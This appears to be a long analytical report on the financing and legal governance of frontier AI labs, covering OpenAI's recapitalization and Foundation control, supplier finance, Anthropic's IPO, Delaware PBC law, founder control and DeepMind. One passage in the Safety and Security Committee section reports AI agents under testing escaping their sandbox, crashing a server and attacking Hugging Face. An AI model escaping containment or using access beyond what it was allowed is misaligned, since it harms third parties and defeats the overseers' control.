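In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares when a stated event occurs. These notes would convert if OpenAI changed its structure to remove the cap on returns. If it did not do this within two years, the investors could ask for their money back.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, set a similar condition in March 2025, when it led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI at a $300 billion valuation. If OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year, SoftBank could cut the round to $20 billion.

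Such conditions tie decisions about the mission to funding. The nonprofit's directors remained legally free to keep the cap, but keeping it would have cost the company up to $20 billion in new money and might have forced it to repay $6.6 billion that it was already spending. The investors did not need votes to put this pressure on the directors. OpenAI's management was also partly responsible, because it agreed to the conditions before the board had settled on a new structure.

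In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and SoftBank went ahead anyway. OpenAI did remove the cap on returns. This is some evidence that the investors wanted uncapped returns more than an end to the nonprofit's control. SoftBank may have concluded that the nonprofit would rarely use its powers, or that a lawsuit by a state attorney general would be worse. Either way, a lab negotiating with investors like these should probably keep control and expect to give them a larger share of the profits in return.

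OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it called a recapitalization, on October 28, 2025. The Foundation received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Taylor valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to further shares, which takes effect if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation planned to spend an initial $25 billion on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

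### Whether the nonprofit made a good trade

Let *V* be the total value the company eventually produces for its owners, and let *C* be the sum of all the investors' caps. Under capped profit, the investors take everything up to *C* and the nonprofit receives the rest:

*V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* is below *C*.

With a 26% stake it receives 0.26*V*. The cap is worth more to the nonprofit when

*V* − *C* > 0.26*V*, or *V* > *C* / 0.74.

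The caps that Fortune reported in 2023 total about $242 billion ($92 billion + $150 billion), so the two arrangements are equal at about $327 billion ($242 billion ÷ 0.74).

| Value produced (*V*) | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $242 billion | $0 | $63 billion |
| $327 billion | $85 billion | $85 billion |
| $500 billion | $258 billion | $130 billion |
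| $1.25 trillion | $1,008 billion | $325 billion |

At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the nonprofit appears to have accepted about half of what the old capped arrangement would have given it. The true loss was probably larger, because a valuation is an average over very different possible outcomes. Suppose OpenAI had a one-in-four chance of producing $2 trillion and would otherwise produce nothing. The average would still be $500 billion, and the nonprofit's 26% stake would be worth $130 billion on average. But the capped arrangement would pay the nonprofit $1,758 billion in the good case, or about $440 billion on average. The nonprofit's loss grows with uncertainty, and few companies have had a more uncertain future than OpenAI.

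These numbers are rough. The 2023 caps did not include later investors, and they were due to rise. If all of *C* had grown by 20% a year for ten years, it would have reached about $1.5 trillion, and the cap would have been better for the nonprofit only if OpenAI were worth more than about $2 trillion. The warrant adds to the Foundation's share in the cases where the cap would have been worth most. OpenAI has not published enough about the warrant's size to include it in the calculation, but it must narrow the gap somewhat.

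Dilution reduces the Foundation's percentage whenever OpenAI sells new shares. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a $122 billion round in March 2026 that valued the company at $852 billion. New investors would receive 122 ÷ 852, or about 14% of the company, and the Foundation's 26% would shrink to about 22% if it bought no shares. That stake would still have been worth about $190 billion, well above the original $130 billion. If the stake falls to a fraction *f*, the point at which the old cap becomes better for the Foundation moves to *C* / (1 − *f*), so dilution makes the old arrangement look slightly better. This comparison slightly understates the stake's advantage, because new investors would have had caps of their own under the old rules.

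A stronger reply from defenders of the recapitalization is that *V* depends on the structure. Investors who refuse to accept a cap will not pay for the compute, and a lab without compute produces much less. This is plausible. A capped company worth $500 billion would give the nonprofit $258 billion, so for a 26% stake to match that, the uncapped company would have to be worth $992 billion, or about twice as much. If the capped company were worth $1.25 trillion, the uncapped one would have to be worth about three times as much. OpenAI's valuation did more than double in the year after the recapitalization, but the whole industry's did too, and Anthropic's rose faster. Nobody can know how OpenAI would have fared with the cap.

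The two arrangements also create different incentives. Under the cap, the nonprofit gained nothing from moderate success and nearly everything from enormous success, so it had a financial reason to favor gambles, which is bad in an organization meant to guard the mission. The stake avoids this problem and gives the Foundation money to spend long before the company has paid out $242 billion in profits. But investors who had reached their caps would have had no financial reason to push for more growth. Under the new structure they will always have one, and it will be strongest when the company's models are most valuable and perhaps most dangerous. If a lab's founders believe that AGI may be worth many trillions of dollars, losing this limit on investors' incentives may matter more than how much money the nonprofit receives.

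### Suppliers as investors

OpenAI's funding round of March 2026 was about 18 times as large as its October 2024 round, and few investors have that much cash. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, of which $35 billion depended on later conditions, and Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia both sell computing to OpenAI, so suppliers committed about two-thirds of the round. As part of the deal, OpenAI expanded its contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years.

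This is supplier finance, in which a company lends to or invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the company's products. Anthropic has used it too. According to Caproasia, in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure, which runs on Nvidia's chips. The two investors could therefore expect revenue worth twice their investment, and they would keep their shares.

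Critics call these deals circular and reasonably suspect that they inflate sales, but a supplier that invests $15 billion to win a $30 billion order still needs the lab to get the other $15 billion from real customers. The greater problem for the mission is that suppliers profit from how much compute a lab buys, whether or not the lab uses it well. A patient shareholder might accept a pause in training that protected the company's reputation, but a chip maker would lose orders because of it.

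Sometimes the lab acquires this interest itself. In October 2025 the chip maker AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises. If OpenAI decided to build fewer data centers, it would now lose part of this reward as well as any lost sales.

Long leases raise no money directly, but they let a lab use data centers that someone else has paid for. Oracle, which agreed in 2025 to supply OpenAI with about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years, has borrowed heavily to build the capacity. In return it gets fixed payments but no vote. This arrangement seems good for the mission as long as the lab can pay. If it can't, its suppliers become creditors, and in bankruptcy the court and the creditors have far more say than the shareholders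 over what happens to the lab's assets, including its models. A nonprofit or trust that controls the board through its shares could then lose much of its power just when a quick sale to the highest bidder would be most dangerous.

Supplier finance also ties the fortunes of a lab's funders together. SoftBank's shares fell 14.5% in Tokyo on November 20, 2026, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). Investors had worried for weeks about whether Nvidia would keep supporting the industry after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly left the company. If a lab loses one of these backers in a downturn, the others may also have less to spend.

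### The stock market

A stock market listing gives a lab access to far more investors than it could find privately. Those investors get shares they can sell on any trading day, regular financial reports, and a legal claim if the company misleads them. The disclosures also inform people who own no shares, since almost everything known about Anthropic's compute commitments comes from its prospectus. The lab, in turn, has to accept a public share price, which affects the value of its employees' pay and the cost of its next fundraising.

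Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidential draft prospectuses with the regulator in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced its filing on June 1 and said this gave it "the option to go public". It had less need of the money than most companies in its position. Quartz (2026) reported that it had recently raised $65 billion privately and that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. OpenAI filed a week later. Dina (2026) reported that OpenAI's banks were working toward a listing as early as the autumn, though the company had not decided on a date.

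Anthropic went ahead and sold its shares at $83 each, and on November 19 they opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the initial sale at $81.3 billion, the largest in history. The shares reached $114.99 that day, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, and closed 17% above the offer price. The banks then exercised their option to sell extra shares. With those and a $26 billion private placement, the total came to $119.5 billion, according to Dina, although some of it went to co-founders selling their own shares. Even if Anthropic had received all of it, the money would cover only about 20 months of compute at the $70.7 billion a year its contracts initially require.

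The price soon fell along with other AI shares. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Anthropic closed at $81.91 on November 24, after trading as low as $75.61. The fall does not affect the cash Anthropic has already raised, but it makes new money more expensive. To raise another $50 billion at $81.91, the company would have to issue about 610 million shares, compared with 435 million at the first day's peak. A week of trading is little evidence of the company's long-term value, but it does show how quickly the terms available to a listed lab can change for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

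OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 at the earliest. Altman gave safety as the reason in a September 11 interview, reported by Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. He said it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" and that OpenAI was happy to wait while it worked on safety and alignment. He also defended the company's complicated structure, arguing that OpenAI must sometimes put its mission ahead of what looks best for the business and its shareholders.

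Safety was probably not the only reason for the delay. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) relayed a June Bloomberg report that the company was considering a delay because technology shares were so volatile. Ma adds that a disappointing start for shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, also influenced the decision. These reports came more than two months before Altman's interview. He may well have been sincere, but a delay that also made financial sense is poor evidence that OpenAI's structure lets it put safety ahead of money.

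Waiting has since become more expensive. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI sought $30 billion from private investors in the autumn and raised less than half of it, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of the $1.4 trillion it wanted. Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), quoting the Guardian, reports that the company's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and almost a fifth below its forecast.

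In September Altman said that OpenAI felt no pressure to go public. That claim was more credible when private investors had just supplied $122 billion. The autumn round raised less than $15 billion, about 2% of the $665 billion in purchases OpenAI had committed to by March. Unless sales recover, OpenAI will have to ask its suppliers for more financing, renegotiate its contracts or sell shares to the public in a weaker market. Selling shares at a lower price would shrink the Foundation's percentage stake faster.

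## Choosing a legal form and writing the mission into it

A lab's legal form determines whom its directors must serve when its funders' wishes conflict with its mission. Founders usually choose the form before they know how much money they will need, and some forms are much harder to change than others.

### Four forms compared

| Form | What directors owe, and to whom | Who can sue them over it | How a lab leaves the form | Money for compute |
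| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit | Care and loyalty to a charitable purpose | Usually fellow directors and the state attorney general | With great difficulty, since the assets must stay in charitable use | Donations and loans, but no sale of shares |
| Public benefit corporation | A balance between profit, the people affected and a stated purpose | Shareholders who own enough shares | A proposal from the board and a majority vote | Shares, on nearly the same terms as an ordinary company |
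| Ordinary company | Care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders | Any shareholder | It has no legal mission to give up | Shares, in the form investors know best |
| Unit of a larger company | Service to the parent's interests | The parent | The parent decides | The parent's profits from other businesses |

The nonprofit form protects a mission best, mainly because it is so hard to leave. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, made its property "irrevocably dedicated" to research on safe AI and barred OpenAI from passing income to any private person. Delaware law also forbids a nonprofit to merge with a public benefit corporation (PBC), so directors can't turn a charity into a company that way. When OpenAI wanted to restructure the for-profit company beneath its nonprofit, it had to get the attorneys general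 of Delaware and California not to object, which took most of a year. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain, counts 20 concessions that the two officials obtained in return.

In an ordinary company, the main pressure on directors comes from investors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms usually take seats on a startup's board and often hold most of the votes between them, which lets them replace senior managers and influence a sale of the company. If the startup later has to raise money at a lower share price, the new investors may insist on a new board. The founders can pursue a mission as long as they can keep raising money on good terms.

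Becoming a PBC doesn't seem to make it much harder for a lab to raise money. Altman told Fortune (2025) that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company", but OpenAI has raised far more as a PBC than it did before. Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021, and by Mowshowitz's count it had raised $141 billion before its listing. Investors may approve of the mission, or they may have read the PBC statute and concluded that it will rarely cost them money.

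### The Delaware statute

OpenAI's company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the state's rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) in eight short sections of its corporate law.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The statute does not specify how much weight directors must give to profit, that benefit or the people the company affects, so a board that favored shareholders in nearly every decision could still argue that it had balanced all three.

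The law protects directors who make these decisions. They owe no duty to the people affected or to the intended beneficiaries, so someone harmed by a reckless release could perhaps sue the company over the harm but could not sue the directors for balancing badly. The law treats directors as having met their duty to shareholders if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and avoided a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning company shares is not in itself a conflict. A failure to balance is not a breach of the duty of loyalty unless the directors had a conflict or the certificate provides otherwise. This matters because Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

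At least once every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement about the public benefit. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards for measuring progress, facts about the results, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The company writes the assessment itself and does not have to publish it. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) notes that many other states require public annual reports and a third-party evaluation, both optional in Delaware.

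Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. In June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported a $965 billion valuation, which made 2% of Anthropic worth about $19 billion. Since Anthropic listed in November, $2 million in shares has been enough, or about 24,400 shares at the November 24 price of $81.91. A small foundation that cares about AI safety could now afford to bring a case.

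OpenAI is still private, and at its autumn valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 2% stake is worth $25 billion. Apart from the Foundation, only Microsoft and a few other very large investors are likely to own that much, and several of them sell computing power to OpenAI. The statute makes no exception for nonvoting shares, so Google, which owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, could have sued over the company's balancing even though it had no say in who sat on the board.

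A company can stop being a PBC by changing its certificate, which in Delaware normally requires a proposal from the board and then a shareholder vote. Until 2020, two-thirds of the outstanding shares had to approve the change. The legislature then lowered the threshold to a simple majority (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020), and did the same for ordinary companies that want to become PBCs. The law firm WSGR, which has advised Anthropic, describes the reform as one of several that made the form easier to adopt, but it also made the form easier to leave. Founders who want their company to stay a PBC can write a higher threshold into the certificate. Who elects the board also matters, because the board can block the change by refusing to propose it.

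### Why the form permits a sacrifice but hardly compels one

Suppose a lab would earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a finished model now, but its safety staff want three more months to test it. If the lab is a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors can approve the delay and openly cite public safety as the reason. They can also consider the staff's concerns, decide that the benefits to users and shareholders outweigh the risk, and release the model. Either decision would almost certainly be lawful if the directors were properly informed and had no conflict of interest.

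Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time in 2024 that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form is "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue the board for neglecting the company's purpose. Shareholders have not tested the duty much either. According to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, no Delaware PBC has been held liable for failing to pursue its mission, and legal scholars could not find a case in which anyone had enforced one. Few frontier labs have been PBCs for long, so this record mostly concerns smaller companies with less at stake. But the first case about a lab would probably still be hard to win, because the statute gives judges so little basis for assessing a decision.

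The flexibility is still worth having because a PBC's board can delay a product and admit that shareholders will lose money. An ordinary board can usually delay one only by describing the delay as good for the company in the long run, which becomes less believable as the cost rises. The difference would probably matter most if someone tried to buy the lab. Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Musk's offer, but a PBC's directors could make a good case for refusing the highest bidder because they did not trust that bidder with the technology.

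The duty this legal form creates leaves so much to directors' judgment that it will protect the mission only as well as the directors want it to. Anthropic's founders did not think the form was enough. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman call it the company's first step. They helped design the second, the trust that elects a majority of the board.

Founders can also make the duty stricter, because the statute sets only a minimum. A certificate can make a failure to balance count as disloyalty, so directors might have to pay damages themselves. It can also require public reports or outside certification, or put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI's certificate does the last of these for safety and security issues, on which its directors must consider only the mission. OpenAI accepted that rule because the attorneys general insisted on it. Nobody outside the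 company can tell how much the rule covers. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI had still not explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security decision.

### How much the wording matters

Whether directors balance profit against a purpose or consider the purpose alone, the wording of the purpose clause determines what they can justify. Anthropic's clause commits the company to "responsible" development for humanity's "long-term benefit", while OpenAI's commits it only to a result, AGI that benefits everyone.

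The word "responsible" in Anthropic's mission sets a standard for how the company behaves while it develops AI. A shareholder could compare its conduct this year with its own safety framework, or with what careful rivals do, and argue that it had fallen short. OpenAI's conduct is harder to challenge under its mission, because nobody can show that AGI has failed to benefit humanity before AGI exists. But OpenAI's clause supports a wider range of sacrifices, since building AI is not itself part of the mission. "Long-term" gives Anthropic's directors a good reason to pass up early profits, although they could also use it to defend almost any risk they take now for a distant benefit.

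Companies often paraphrase their purposes in public, but the paraphrase does not bind them. In 2024, Time described Anthropic's mission as ensuring that "transformative AI helps people and society flourish". This is a more generous promise than the one in the company's certificate of incorporation, and shareholders could not enforce it.

OpenAI's description of its mission became controversial early in 2026. American nonprofits have to describe their mission in a yearly tax return. Willison (2026) points out that this description has some legal weight, since the tax authority can use it to judge whether an organization still deserves its tax exemption. In its filing for 2023, OpenAI described a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The mission description in the 2024 filing, released in November 2025, mentioned neither safety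 nor financial return.

The texts reproduced in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) show the word "safely" only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although Gioino wrote that every return before the new wording had contained it. All the returns before 2022 mentioned building "safe AI technology". The new wording closely follows OpenAI's 2018 Charter.

Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who drew attention to the change, thinks it shows that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of safety. He argues that if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who is otherwise critical of OpenAI's structure, disagrees. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he says that removing the word was "not that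 consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and security, and the Foundation can veto decisions about them.

Fried is right about the tax return, which does not create the directors' duties. But Ebrahim's worry applies more strongly to the company's certificate. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide a safety question, and the mission is that AGI should benefit all of humanity. A director who wanted an early release could argue in good faith that a billion people would benefit from having the model sooner. That argument would be harder to make if the certificate included the word "safely". The attorneys general partly filled this gap by requiring the company to adopt the Charter, which includes a commitment to long-term safety, as its guiding principles. But Not For Private Gain points out that the Charter is not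 part of the certificate, so the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project does not legally bind the company.

The other deleted phrase, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", may be the greater loss. It had been in every tax return since 2016, and it described how OpenAI expected to choose when money and the mission conflicted. Deleting it made the filing more accurate, but that is hardly reassuring. The phrase had stopped being true long before OpenAI removed it, since a company with $665 billion of purchases on order is heavily constrained by the need for revenue.

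Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* urged OpenAI to define in its certificate what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. A certificate is public and takes a formal vote to change, so these definitions would last longer than ones in a blog post. But a technical definition of safety written in 2021 would probably have missed most of what worries researchers now. A lab could avoid this problem by writing a procedure into its certificate instead. For example, the certificate could bar the release of any model that fails the company's current safety framework, and require a public explanation whenever the board weakens the framework. Directors would keep their discretion over technical questions, and a court could check whether the company had followed the procedure.

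### Founder control

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment", wording general enough to fit almost any company. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report, so on paper xAI had accepted more scrutiny than Delaware law requires.

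xAI gave up this status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The public learned of it only in 2025, when CNBC found the change in state records, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relates. In the meantime Fortune had listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form. OpenAI needed months of negotiation with two attorneys general to loosen its nonprofit's control, but xAI ended its legal commitment to the public with a filing that hardly anyone noticed. It announced a $6 billion funding round the same month. It is not clear whether investors had asked for the change, and Anthropic's fundraising suggests that xAI did not need to make it. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which Musk also controls.

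Two of OpenAI's best-known former leaders have also done without mission guardians. Ilya Sutskever helped to dismiss Altman in 2023, so he had seen what happened when a nonprofit board used its power. When he co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, he tried to protect its mission by planning to sell nothing until the company had built a safe superintelligence. Without customers, it would have no release dates to meet. But a plan is easy to change, and by late 2025 Sutskever was saying publicly that he saw more value in releasing AI gradually. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made her company, Thinking Machines, a PBC. Press reports in 2025 said she also had enough votes on its board to overrule the other directors.

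Meta is the largest example. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, owns about 13% of the company but holds roughly 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Meta is an ordinary company with no public purpose in its certificate, so its directors owe their duties to shareholders. Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace all of them.

Founder control has advantages for a lab with a mission. A founder with a majority of the votes can refuse any takeover bid, which protects the company from the amoral drift that Hart and Zingales described. Founders also tend to have the loyalty of the staff, which OpenAI's nonprofit directors lacked when they dismissed Altman. If a founder orders a pause, employees are less likely to revolt, and no separate body has to agree first. Fried thinks that getting a trust's approval can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Like founder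 control, a trust depends on the people in charge, and the public usually knows much less about trustees than about founders.

Meta has lost more than $60 billion on virtual reality since 2020, and nobody could make Zuckerberg stop even when its shares fell by almost two-thirds in 2022. A founder with that much power could also accept a long and expensive delay for the sake of safety.

The objection to founder control is that nobody can make the founder act for the mission. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that releasing AI models openly was good for the world and made them safer. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released this way. He may have been right both times, but no one outside the company could hold him to either position. Founder control also does nothing about the founder's own financial interest, which is usually larger than anyone else's.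 A founder may also die, sell the company or change, and all of the power then stays with whoever holds the votes. OpenAI's other founders took this danger seriously in 2017, when they refused to let Elon Musk have majority control. Founder control is a reasonable choice for people who know and trust the founder, but these companies promise to benefit humanity, and most people do not know the founder well enough to have that trust.

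### A rich parent

A lab inside a wealthy company can avoid most of the fundraising that changed OpenAI. Google bought DeepMind, a London research lab, in 2014 and paid for its researchers and computing while DeepMind earned almost nothing from outside customers. In 2019 DeepMind lost about £477 million, and its parent company forgave about £1.1 billion in loans to it. During those years DeepMind developed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and later gave the predictions to scientists for free. A lab that had to satisfy investors every 18 months might have found this hard to justify.

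A large parent may also be more cautious because it has more to lose. By 2022 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, that it had not released to the general public, and its managers told employees that mistakes would hurt Google's reputation more than a startup's. This caution was genuine, but it ended when OpenAI released ChatGPT and threatened Google's main business. Google announced its own chatbot within about ten weeks, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group to speed up its work.

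DeepMind's founders had tried to prepare for this kind of conflict. When they sold the company to Google, they obtained promises of an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology, then spent years negotiating for legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they believed no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. According to the Journal, DeepMind's staff learned that a board of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of their work.

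Google had little reason to grant DeepMind legal independence. It owned the company, had paid its losses for seven years, and would have given up control of a technology that it increasingly needed. The founders could threaten to leave, but they would have had to leave behind the computers, the models and most of their colleagues. They had far more bargaining power in 2014, before they sold the company. Founders who want legal independence have a better chance of getting it if they insist on it before they accept the money.

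The promises they did obtain did not last. Google never disclosed who sat on the original ethics board. In 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter objecting to Google's military contracts, and in February 2025 Google dropped the pledge in its AI principles not to develop AI for weapons. A unit's employees can protest such decisions but have no legal standing to challenge them.

Legal independence might not have protected DeepMind for long. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. Unilever responded by giving the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel, and later spun off its whole ice cream business. Fried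 and his co-author, Idan Reiter, conclude that the directors brought about the result they had tried to prevent. An independent DeepMind would have been in a weaker position than Ben & Jerry's, which supported itself through its own sales, because Google could have won most arguments by limiting DeepMind's access to computing power.

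## Giving control to a nonprofit parent: OpenAI

OpenAI also has a parent, but it is a charity. The OpenAI Foundation controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, by choosing its directors, and one of the Foundation's committees can stop the release of a model. Before October 2025, the nonprofit had more power because it managed the for-profit directly, so its board could decide any question about the business. Now the company's own board decides most questions, and the Foundation has to act through the people it appoints or a short list of vetoes.

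### Class N shares

The Foundation owns two kinds of shares in the company. Its ordinary shares, about 26% of the total in October 2025, give it a claim on profits, and its Class N shares give it control. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they generally carry no vote.) The California Attorney General (2025) set out OpenAI's Class N rights in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give the shares up.

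Selling new shares can therefore shrink the Foundation's 26% stake without weakening its control. Under the memorandum, the Foundation could even sell all its ordinary shares to pay for grants and still appoint every director.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- merge, sell itself or sell material assets;
- issue more Class N shares, or create other shares that can vote for directors, with an exception for some Class B shares;
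- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares.

The Foundation's power to remove directors is weaker than its power to appoint them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described both powers as belonging to the Foundation alone, but the memorandum uses the word "sole" only for appointments. Not For Private Gain found the explanation in the company's certificate, which also lets other shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

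Such a vote would be hard to win. If every share votes and the Foundation opposes the removal with a 26% stake, about 90% of the other shares have to support it. At 22%, the Foundation's estimated stake after the March 2026 funding round, about 85% would have to. The Foundation could block a removal by itself only if it owned more than a third of the shares. But even if the other owners succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements. With nine directors on the company's board, investors could remove three in a year. The threat of removal might still make a director more careful about offending investors.

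### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping advanced AI under human control, joined in September 2026. Longterm Wiki lists two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, as members in October 2025. Both also sit on the company's board, though the committee's chair is not allowed to.

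The committee oversees how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. It can require the company to add safeguards or halt a release, even when the risk thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework would allow the release. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI has not published that contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders don't know exactly what the committee can veto.

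Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, without a vote. He receives whatever information the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety. This protects him from directors who want to keep him uninformed, but it doesn't help much if employees fail to tell the directors about a problem.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. In May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Kolter testified that it had twice formally requested a delay of a model, and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. He recalled no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. Some of these delays may predate the recapitalization, since the committee does. There is no public record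 of the committee permanently blocking a release. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's management respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays that did the company little harm.

A much harder challenge came in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had on June 27 linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later, and the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

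A veto over releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee's authority also covers development, so it could probably have demanded better safeguards, but only if someone had told it about the problem in time. A few part-time directors can't follow every test at a company with thousands of employees. They need staff who can read incident reports and question researchers, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed any for this purpose.

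Christiano will probably make the committee more demanding. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Someone with these views is unlikely to approve management's proposals without scrutiny. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is a good standard for the committee too, but outsiders can't apply it until they know which models the committee delayed and what changed as a result.

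### What the attorneys general required

The committee's powers are among the conditions the attorneys general of Delaware and California set for not opposing the recapitalization. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". OpenAI had originally proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, so the two officials obtained much more than the company first offered.

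The table lists the main conditions besides the Class N rights and the committee's powers. The last column is based mostly on Not For Private Gain's September 2026 audit.

| Subject | Condition | Position in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission | The company has the same mission as the Foundation and publishes the Charter | In place |
| Safety decisions | Directors consider only the mission | In the certificate, but OpenAI has not explained which decisions count |
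| Separate directors | Within a year, one director besides the committee's chair serves only on the Foundation's board | Met when Christiano joined on September 9 |
| Independence | Most of the company's directors are independent, in the judgment of the company's board | Altman is the only employee, but several others have business ties to OpenAI |
| Support | The company gives the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge | OpenAI has not published the agreement |
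| Reporting | The company reports publicly each year on its progress toward the mission | First report not yet published |
| Meetings | Foundation directors are available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | Presumably in place, though nothing about the meetings is public |
| Notice | The Foundation warns the attorneys general 21 days before it approves a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | No known case yet |

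The most unusual of these rules concerns safety decisions. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" besides the mission. The rule also covers everything the committee's members do in that role. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, directors may count a $5 billion loss from a safety delay as a reason to release the model now.

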